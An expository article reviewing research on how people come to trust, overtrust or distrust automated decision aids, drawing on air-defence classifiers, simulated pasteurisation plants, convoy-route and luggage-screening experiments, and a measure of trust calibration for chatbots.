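# How user trust in automated systems depends on input sources and the scope of outputs

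## What automated decision aids do and what it means to trust them

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a classification or a recommendation to act on. Such aids warn pilots of other traffic, mark suspicious patches on medical scans and point plant operators to the valve that has probably failed. A simple example from air defence is an aid that labels approaching aircraft as friend or foe.

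Its inputs include radar measurements of each aircraft's position, height and speed, and any reply from the aircraft's transponder to a coded radio challenge, which an enemy should be unable to answer. It also uses a stored file of the day's flight plans and the corridors set aside for friendly traffic, along with radio reports from neighbouring units. The processing compares these inputs with rules or learned patterns, so that an aircraft that answers the challenge and keeps to a corridor counts as a friend, while one that stays silent and dives towards a defended site counts as a foe. The output is a label (friend, foe or unknown) beside a symbol on a screen. The user is the operator at that screen, who usually cannot see the aircraft and may have very little time to decide whether to fire.

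The US Army's Patriot missile system combines this kind of aid with a weapon. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes its development. Anti-aircraft guns had relied on volume of fire. From the mid-1950s, long-range bombers had to be stopped with expensive missiles, so commanders had to pick the unit best placed to fire one missile, or at most two. A computer system called Missile Minder later recommended which unit should engage which threat, and Patriot, fielded in the early 1980s, moved part of that decision logic into the weapon. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It also fired on friendly forces, at a rate that Hawley and colleagues call unacceptable and attribute to wrong classifications of what the radar was tracking.

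### The four functions and their levels

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions, which roughly follow the order in which a person would deal with the same problem.

| Function | In the aircraft aid |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar sweeps the sky and the system picks out the returns worth following |
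| Analysing information | The system combines speed, height, route and transponder reply into a label |
| Selecting a decision | The system recommends firing or holding fire, and picks a launcher |
| Carrying out the decision | The system launches the missile |

An aid that only labels aircraft does nothing beyond the analysis. The operator still makes the decision, although the word "foe" on the screen strongly influences it. Patriot in automatic mode performs all four functions.

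Each function can also be automated to different degrees. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it presents every possible action, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts first, then informs the operator automatically (level 7), on request (level 8) or only if its program calls for it (level 9). At level 10 it ignores the operator. A system can be at different levels for different functions. For example, a crew may leave the tracking of aircraft entirely to the machine but keep the launch at level 5. The scale measures authority, meaning how much the system may do without a person's approval, and a system with a lot of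 authority may still have very few possible outputs.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that designers should sometimes keep people active in controlling a process even where full automation would, in theory, perform better. They wanted designers to weigh how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and how it affects the operator's workload, awareness and skill. Automation turns an operator into a supervisor, and people supervise badly when little happens. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The right of veto at level 6 is therefore of little use if the operator has stopped watching.

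### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust matters because the operator cannot check everything the aid does. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. An operator would not need to trust the aid if they could see every aircraft plainly, because they would be certain which was which, or if they lost nothing by a wrong label, because they would not be vulnerable.

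Lee and See separate this attitude from what comes before and after it. They use a model by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that the aid labelled nearly every aircraft correctly in exercises, so she comes to trust it and intends to follow its labels. When it labels an aircraft "friend", she holds her fire. Only this last step is reliance, which means acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it.

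Some earlier writers used "trust" to mean the behaviour itself. Lee and See object that a person's workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do, so a researcher who equates trust with behaviour will attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a quality of the trusted party. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which is about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reduced a long list of candidate qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a particular domain. Benevolence means wishing the other person well, apart from any personal gain, and integrity means keeping to principles the other person accepts. A lack of any one of them can undermine trust. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to a junior colleague may be the wrong person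 to tell about a mistake, and a kind mentor who does not know the company may do real damage.

An aid's trustworthiness depends mostly on how reliable it is in the conditions where it is used. The operator's opinion of the aircraft classifier doesn't affect how well it handles jamming or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. She may trust it more or less than its reliability warrants, and researchers call the match between trust and trustworthiness calibration.

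People can rely on something they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. People commonly rely on machines they distrust because they are ordered to or have no alternative. For example, if several missiles are closing in and an operator has no other source of information, she may act on the aid's labels while doubting every one of them. People can also trust an aid without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it, and others for whom setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

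Whether a person follows an aid depends on the stakes as well as on trust. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk only if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. An operator with the same level of trust may therefore accept a "foe" label when she is filling in a log but want a second source before she fires. If an experiment counts only how often people follow an aid, researchers cannot tell whether trust changed or the stakes did. Mayer and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure trust with a questionnaire or similar method, and risk-taking by observing behavior.

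### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong. One is misuse, which means relying on a system where it is not good enough. The term does not imply malice here, though it often does in writing about computer security or AI. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

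Disuse means rejecting a system in situations where it is good enough. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators refused to work with automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the event they detect is.

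Some invented figures for the aircraft aid show why the rarity of hostile aircraft matters. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft approach and ten of them are hostile. The aid catches nine of the ten and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the 990 friendly aircraft as foes. That makes about 59 "foe" labels, of which nine are right. An aircraft labelled "foe" therefore has about a 15 in 100 chance of being hostile, up from 1 in 100 before the label, which is ample reason to look again. But an operator who sees about 50 false alarms for nine real ones will be tempted to ignore the label, and doing so would let the nine hostile aircraft through.

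Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence. An operator makes an error of commission if she fires on an aircraft because the system labelled it "foe", although it is climbing steadily along a civil air route. She makes an error of omission if she fails to respond to a hostile aircraft plainly visible on her screen because the system did not label it.

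Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether an aid could make people worse at a task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and the other half had only the flight instruments. The aid was very reliable, though not perfect. The students without it did better, even though designers introduce such aids to reduce human error. The size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews, since the participants were students in a simple simulator.

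Misuse and automation bias overlap, but misuse is reliance judged to be inappropriate, while automation bias is one possible cause of that reliance. A tired operator with six other tasks may rely on a poor aid without being especially deferential to machines. The cause of the bias itself is still under discussion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts, one that treats the bias as a mental shortcut to save effort and another that treats it as a product of too much trust. The remedies would probably differ. Showing people the aid's true error rate should help if they overrate it, but may do little if they follow the aid because checking is hard work.

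### Whether trust is the right word for a machine

Some object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. This objection can draw on Mayer and colleagues, who restrict trust to another party who seems to act with a will of its own. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no one there to whom he has made himself vulnerable. A radar classifier has no will either, so on this view its operator relies on it without trusting it, and its failure would not be a betrayal.

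The usual reply drops the requirement that the trusted party have a will. To explain a person's behavior, it is enough that she expects help from something and will suffer if the help does not come. Lee and See defend this wider use of "trust" with laboratory and workplace studies, which have measured the attitude consistently and found that people tend to use the automation they trust and reject the automation they do not. People also respond to computers in social ways. In one line of research they cite, software that told users "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant personalities, while softer wording appealed to submissive ones. These responses matter even under the stricter definition, which depends only on how the trusted party is perceived.

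The comparison with the weather is also imperfect, because engineers built the classifier to serve a goal that the operator shares, and she can be right or wrong about what they intended. Lee and See count the designers' purpose among the grounds of trust in a machine. The objection still holds for blame. After a friendly aircraft has gone down, it makes little sense to reproach the classifier, and any talk of broken trust should be about the people who built it, tested it or ordered its use. The wider sense of trust is enough for predicting whether an operator will act on a label.

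### Where the inputs come from, and how much comes out

Suppose two aircraft appear on the screen, both labelled "foe". One label is based on a radar return two seconds old, and the other on a flight plan from that morning and a report radioed in by a neighbouring unit. The screen may not show this difference, and the operator may not know about it. Does her trust depend on where the inputs come from?

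Suppose also that the aid can not only choose among three labels but also explain its reasoning in ordinary language, answer questions or draft a plan for the whole defence. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues repeated Parasuraman and Riley's remark that automation of decision making, planning and creative thinking "remains rare". Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, have since made it common. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must specify what they are to be trusted to do. That is easy to specify for an aid that chooses among three labels, but hard for a system that can write almost anything. Does the range of a system's possible outputs affect how much people trust it?

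## How an aid's record, errors and reputation shape trust

An operator deciding whether to act on the label "foe" can draw on her knowledge of how often the aid was right last month, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. Lee and See call these three bases of trust performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the aid does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how the aid works and whether that method suits the situation. An operator who knows that the aircraft aid depends heavily on transponder replies has reason to doubt a "foe" label on a friendly aircraft with electrical trouble, even if the aid has never been wrong before. Purpose is why the designers built the aid and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An aid designed to tell airliners from bombers may be no help with a small drone. The three bases correspond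 roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other, with the designers' intentions taking the place of benevolence.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. Steady results suggest a sound method, and a clear purpose suggests that the results will be good. Lee and See argue, mostly from research on trust between people, that trust with only one basis is fragile. After an unexplained error, an operator who knows only the aid's record can't predict when the next one will come. If she knows that jamming caused the error, she can keep trusting the aid on days without jamming.

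The order in which these bases develop is less clear. In close relationships, people tend to find a partner predictable, then dependable, and only later have faith in them. The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to grow the same way, but her experiments with Neville Moray suggested that faith came first. Lee and See attribute this to operators often reading what a machine is for before they see it run. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) also found that dependability was the best predictor in a partly automated car. No fixed sequence has held up across these experiments, which fits Lee and See's view that people build trust from whatever information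 they have at the time.

### What people bring with them

People have some trust in an aid before they use it. Jieun Lee describes a 2015 model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who reviewed studies of trust in automation published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload, risk, mood and the person's confidence in her own skill. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Part of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or from experience with similar technology, and the rest changes as the person sees how the system performs.

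People can be trusting without being gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

Reputation can also outweigh what people observe. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in one experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. In another, people thought a television set presented as a news specialist delivered better content than one presented as a generalist.

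### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes with a machine's record comes from a simulated milk plant. Pasteurisation heats raw milk enough to kill germs without spoiling it, so the operator must balance the milk's flow against the heat. John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, and Neville Moray published the first of these experiments in 1992. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each one to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately.

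Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled a participant's trust on a given trial from her trust on the trial before, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form, the model is

T(t) = φT(t − 1) + aP(t) − bF(t)

where T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is how well the plant performed, and F(t) is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there was not. The numbers a and b give the weight of performance and of faults, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose, to take invented values, that b is 3 and φ is 0.7. A single fault then lowers trust by 3 points on the trial where it happens, by 2.1 points on the next trial and by about 1.5 on the one after. Five trials after the fault, about half a point of the loss remains. Trust therefore has inertia: an operator's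 rating today still reflects a fault from several trials ago.

In this equation, trust eventually recovers almost completely from a single fault, but the trust of Lee and Moray's participants recovered less fully. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who switch to manual control no longer see what the automatic pump would have done, so they miss the successes that would have restored their trust. An aid that only labels aircraft avoids this problem, because an operator who doesn't rely on its labels can still compare them with other evidence.

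Later studies of automated driving found that trust recovered more fully. In one that Jieun Lee describes, the car occasionally signalled the driver to take over because it could not handle the situation. Trust dipped just after each request, then continued to rise as the driver experienced more error-free driving. These drivers were warned of the failure and soon saw the system working again, which may explain why their trust recovered better than the plant operators' did.

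When a fault persists instead of being repaired, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, and then it can rise again even though the machine is still faulty. The effect depends on whether people can predict the error. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used a similar plant. Drawing on this study and later work, Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers a tenth too little milk, but not for one that delivers slightly too much or too little at random.

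Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a pump spread to the pump's other function, but not to independent components. This is some evidence that people can direct their distrust at the faulty part of a system. An operator who catches the aircraft aid misreading transponders might still trust its speed measurements if she sees the two as separate, but she can't separate them if the aid shows her only a single label.

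These experiments disagree on how much trust changes. Muir and Moray reported that, with a few notable exceptions, operators' trust changed very little with experience. Jieun Lee's thesis, which began with a replication on 12 male students, found that faults had relatively small effects on trust in the plant. Participants in such studies also had no job or product at stake, so the direction of the changes is better established than their size.

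### When operators take back control

Whether an operator leaves a pump on automatic depends on her confidence in herself as well as her trust in the machine. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

This comparison helps explain why a small loss of trust can produce a large change in behaviour. If two operators both rate their trust in a pump at 7 out of 10 and a fault lowers it to 5, the one who rates her own skill at 6 takes over, while the one who rates hers at 3 leaves the pump on automatic. The second then sees the pump working well and regains her trust, while the first gets little further evidence about it. A modest difference between two people can grow in this way until one works almost entirely by hand and the other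 almost entirely with the machine.

John Lee tested the idea in his doctoral research, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Part of that figure comes from the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, rather than from the gap between trust and self-confidence. Another experiment under different fault conditions gave similar results. In the last of the four experiments, operators checked the automation they distrusted more often than the automation they trusted.

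Operators who trust a machine check it less, which makes sense because their attention is limited. They therefore miss some of its occasional faults, which protects its good reputation. Their trust may keep growing even though the machine's record has not improved.

Studies outside the milk plant also support the role of self-confidence. In an experiment with a car navigation aid, described by Lee and See, the same errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers who knew the city had a better alternative to the aid. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another study that Lee and See cite, the experimenters based an automated system's performance on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

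### What a single success or failure does

The milk-plant experiments contained few faults, which made it hard to tell how trust responds to different kinds of error. Yang and colleagues designed a task with many more errors. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and later tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but did not know how often it was right.

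| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The other two combinations occurred too rarely to analyse. When everything else in the trial was the same, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success did. By that rough measure, an aid would have to be right about 75% of the time to keep its user's trust steady.

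Someone who simply kept count of how often a mostly reliable aid was right would also react more strongly to failures than to successes, so a stronger reaction does not by itself show that people overreact to errors. Suppose a user has seen n trials and estimates the aid's reliability as m, the proportion it got right. One more success raises that estimate by (1 − m)/(n + 1), while one more failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). A failure therefore moves the estimate m/(1 − m) times as far as a success. If the aid has been right 75 per cent of the time, the ratio is 3, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed. At 90 per cent it is 9, because a failure is much more surprising.

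Other results suggest that the participants were not just counting how often the aid was right. If they had been, the size of their trust adjustments should have differed between the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and the one that was right 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference, although with 75 people divided among three groups they could have missed a modest one.

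The outcome of the trial also affected trust, which is harder to justify. When participants were right at first and the aid gave them wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In air defence, it could lead a crew to excuse an aid's error in labelling an airliner "foe" because someone noticed in time and held fire, even though the error is as much evidence about the aid's reliability as it would have been if the crew had shot the airliner down.

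The user's own performance also affected trust. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant had been wrong at first than when she had been right. Wrong advice appeared to lower trust more when she had been right, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust in a machine and confidence in oneself are probably related, though earlier researchers had treated them as independent. This complicates the comparison in the milk-plant experiments, since handling a trial well may also change how an operator judges the machine.

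Over many trials, these small changes bring users' trust roughly into line with the aid's reliability. Final trust averaged 56.6 with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 73.8 at 80 per cent and 81.6 at 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues had also measured participants' general tendency to trust automation beforehand, on a scale of up to 100, and it still had an effect after 40 trials. In their statistical model, ten extra percentage points of reliability were associated with about 13 more points of final trust, and ten extra points of trusting disposition with about 4.5. The aid's record therefore mattered more than disposition in this task, where users had immediate feedback on every decision.

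The timing of an aid's errors can affect trust even when the total number of errors is the same. Lee and See report that people who start with an unreliable aid trust and use it less, even after it improves. Trust stays higher when an aid starts well and then declines. A system that performs poorly in its first week may therefore lose users whom its later performance would have satisfied.

### Easy mistakes and the expectation of perfection

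Users lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes an error they think they would never have made themselves. Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested this in 2006 by giving people an automated aid for detecting targets. Some aids made mistakes only on difficult trials, while others also failed on easy ones. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall.

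The reasoning behind this reaction is sound when applied to people. A radiologist who overlooks an obvious fracture will probably overlook subtle ones too, because the same skill finds both. The inference is weaker for a machine, because the tasks that are hard for it may not be the ones that are hard for people. A classifier could confuse two aircraft that look nothing alike to a person, because their radar returns are similar, and still separate other pairs that no person could tell apart. An obvious error is therefore better evidence that the machine works differently from its user than that it will fail on everything the user finds harder.

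People's expectations also shape how errors affect their trust. Lee and See cite research by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues suggesting that people who expect automation to be perfect may reject it once they find that it isn't. The same team found that people were more likely to reject help from automated aids than from human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. An ordinary mistake gives people more reason to change their minds about a machine than about a human colleague, because they already expect colleagues to make mistakes.

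In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust, possibly because a plausible reason for an error can make it seem like an exception.

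This fits the finding from the milk plant that people can tolerate a fault they understand. But the plant operators had learned when and how the pump would go wrong, and they could use that knowledge. A general account of why an aid might make mistakes may not help a user recognise the next one. An explanation therefore needs to identify the risky cases to improve her decisions as well as her opinion of the aid.

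### Who the adviser is said to be

Users of many automated aids now also get advice from people, and the two sources do not always agree. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller, and the planes collided.

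Lee and See describe a variant of the milk-plant experiment in which participants could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the pump performed badly, but it was more closely linked to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they also delegated more if they believed they themselves appeared less trustworthy. This may be because people share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible for what a machine does.

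An adviser's pedigree is the expertise that people attribute to it before they have seen it perform. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems*, asked people to screen airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid. The adviser was described as a novice or an expert, and its actual accuracy was high or low. Participants depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" human. However, when the "expert" machine made errors, they relied on it significantly less than on the "expert" human. Describing a machine as an expert can therefore reduce trust in it once it makes mistakes, because people expect more of it.

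People in that experiment consistently reported trusting automation more than humans, even when they relied more on the human. A questionnaire alone would not have shown the drop in reliance on the "expert" machine.

An aid's reputed expertise also seems to change how people interpret the confidence it reports. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid that was labelled "expert" or "novice" and reported 25, 50 or 75 per cent confidence. Participants were more willing to follow the "expert" aid than the "novice" one when both reported high confidence.

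### Human against machine on the convoy route

The most direct comparisons of human and machine advisers come from the Convoy Leader task, in which participants choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of insurgent activity and past bombings points to one route, a human adviser recommends another, and a third has no recommendation.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) gave the task to 40 people and varied the danger of attack from low to high. Participants followed the human less when the danger was high, which suggests that they relied more on the map, but they did not report a matching change in whom they intended to rely on.

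Pearson and colleagues got a different result from 126 undergraduates, who each made a single choice after seeing the map and a 30-second video of an intelligence officer. Participants who thought the situation riskier reported more trust in the officer (a standardised coefficient of 0.23, where 1 or −1 would be a very strong link), but trust in the map did not vary with perceived risk. Those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less (−0.25). A general disposition to trust was a stronger predictor than risk or workload, at 0.50 for the officer and 0.33 for the map.

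These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and observed what people did, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked people how risky the situation felt and how much they trusted each source. Someone may say they trust an officer and still choose the route with fewer bomb sites. Trust in the officer may also have caused the sense of risk, by leading people to take his warnings seriously. The workload result is even less certain, because answers to the workload questionnaire were not very consistent with one another.

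The task also confounds the type of adviser with the kind of information it gives. The map shows evidence that participants can inspect, while the officer gives a conclusion based on information that participants cannot see. Participants who prefer the map under high risk might therefore prefer to check the evidence themselves. An experiment to separate these effects would need a human who points to the evidence and a machine that gives only its conclusion.

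Later versions of the task added pedigree by describing the human and automated advisers as having more or less expertise. In *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), participants tended to trust the human more, even when the machine seemed to have similar expertise. They trusted the machine more only when its pedigree was far greater. Members of the same team saw the same pattern among 200 participants who each made eight route decisions, including two where the advisers disagreed. In the 2019 study, participants' stated trust strongly predicted whose advice they took, unlike in the luggage-screening experiment.

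In other tasks, people prefer advice from machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved their own estimates towards advice they received. Someone who first guesses 100, hears advice of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 per cent of the way. In direct comparisons, people moved further towards advice from an algorithm than towards advice from a person, although they could not see how the algorithm worked. They also gave both kinds of advice less weight than it deserved.

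So people do not seem to have a general preference for humans or machines. Madhavan's luggage screeners favoured a novice machine over a novice human, while the convoy participants favoured the human unless the machine had much better credentials. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. A numerical estimate seems suited to a computer, while a route through a hostile city may seem to need the judgement of someone who knows the area. None of these experiments varied the task widely enough to test that explanation.

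### Deference without a good record

The experiments with repeated feedback suggest that trust largely follows an aid's record, but people also defer to aids that have not proved reliable. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in which people in a simulation identified targets as enemy combatants or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy. People who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their minds.

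This result rules out the idea that people defer only to advisers who have proved themselves. It is consistent with the findings about self-confidence, since the images left participants unsure of their own judgement, and an unsure person has less reason to resist advice. How much of the record a user can see also matters. Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was right. An air-defence operator may never learn whether an aircraft that turned away was hostile, so her opinion of the aid may continue to depend on how intelligent it appears. Participants in the robot experiments also knew that nobody would die. With a real weapon, people might take more care, or might be more anxious to share the decision.

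In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national-security setting with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI may therefore make beginners less cautious before they know enough to spot its errors.

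Knowledge of the task itself may have a different effect. *Leading the Convoy* compared civilian students with 29 members of US special operations forces, using the same route-choosing exercise as Lyons and Stokes. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the students to choose the route that neither adviser had recommended. They also saw the situation as less risky and the task as less demanding. The soldiers were about twenty years older on average, so their training may not be the only reason for these differences. The exercise did not establish whether their choice of route was better.

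## Matching trust to reliability, and how the match is measured

In most of the experiments described so far, people came to trust reliable aids more than unreliable ones. An operator who does this can still rely on an aid at the wrong moments, because her trust may be consistently too high, or may suit the aid's average performance but not the case in front of her. Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

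### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches what the aid can do. Trust that exceeds the aid's capability is overtrust and can lead to misuse. Trust that falls short of it, which Lee and See call distrust, can lead to disuse. An operator who expects an aid to be right 80 per cent of the time is calibrated if the aid is right that often.

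Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator works with three aids that are right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and she expects 80 per cent from each. Her trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution. A colleague who expects 50, 60 and 70 per cent has excellent resolution, because her trust rises point for point with reliability, but poor calibration, because she underrates every aid by 20 points. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones.

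Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Lee and See call specificity about parts functional specificity. An operator may know exactly how often an aircraft aid was right this month and last month, but not that most of its errors come from misread transponders. Her trust is calibrated and has good resolution, but it lacks functional specificity. Another operator's trust may have some functional specificity but poor calibration, because she knows that the transponder reading is the weak part but expects it to be right 98 per cent of the time when the true figure is 85.

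Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability and situation. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the aid less as soon as jamming starts, or when the data behind a label is out of date. If it is low, her trust reflects only long-term changes. The inertia that Lee and Moray found in their pasteurisation experiment reduces temporal specificity, because a fault keeps trust depressed after the machine has recovered.

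### How a calibrated operator can lose five points

Suppose an aid reports whether an aerial photograph contains a vehicle. It is right on 90 per cent of clear images and 60 per cent of cluttered ones, and two thirds of the images are clear. Overall, it is right on 80 per cent of images (2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 60). The operator alone is right on 75 per cent of each kind.

| What the operator does | Right on clear images | Right on cluttered images | Right overall |
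|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Follows the aid only on clear images | 90% | 75% | 85% |

An operator who believes that the aid is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated on average. Since 80 is more than 75, she has reason to follow it on every image, and she ends up five points below what she could have achieved. She can see whether an image is cluttered, but her trust doesn't change when it is. Repeating the aid's overall accuracy would not help, because she already knows it and needs a separate figure for each kind of image.

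She might do even better than 85 per cent by noticing when her own judgement is unreliable, but people often miss such gains. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people searched X-ray images of luggage for knives, with and without an aid that was 93 per cent reliable. The experiment replicated earlier findings that people with an aid perform below the statistical ideal.

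### Turning the match into a number

A direct way to measure calibration is to subtract an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built this into a chatbot that people used for tasks in hiring, finance and law. At each step t, the program calculated

Δ(t) = H(t) − M(t)

where H is the estimate of human trust and M is the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A tolerance, τ, determines how large a gap matters. If Δ is greater than τ, the program records overtrust, and if Δ is less than −τ, it records undertrust. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. Ding and colleagues set τ between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task.

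For the operator with the aerial photographs, H and M are both 0.80, so the gap is zero and the formula classes her as well calibrated. But the gap is −0.10 on clear images, where she trusts the aid too little, and +0.20 on cluttered ones, where she trusts it too much. These errors cancel in the average. The result therefore depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the cases used to compare trust with reliability.

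To measure M, a researcher needs to know how often the system is right on similar cases. Ding and colleagues started M at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Hidden observers then raised or lowered it when they judged an answer to contain a flaw or a correction. Participants' trust started below the exam score, so every session began in "undertrust". In one legal session, the gap was −0.267 before the participant had seen any answers. That participant may well have been right to be cautious, since a score on a general exam is weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles an employment dispute.

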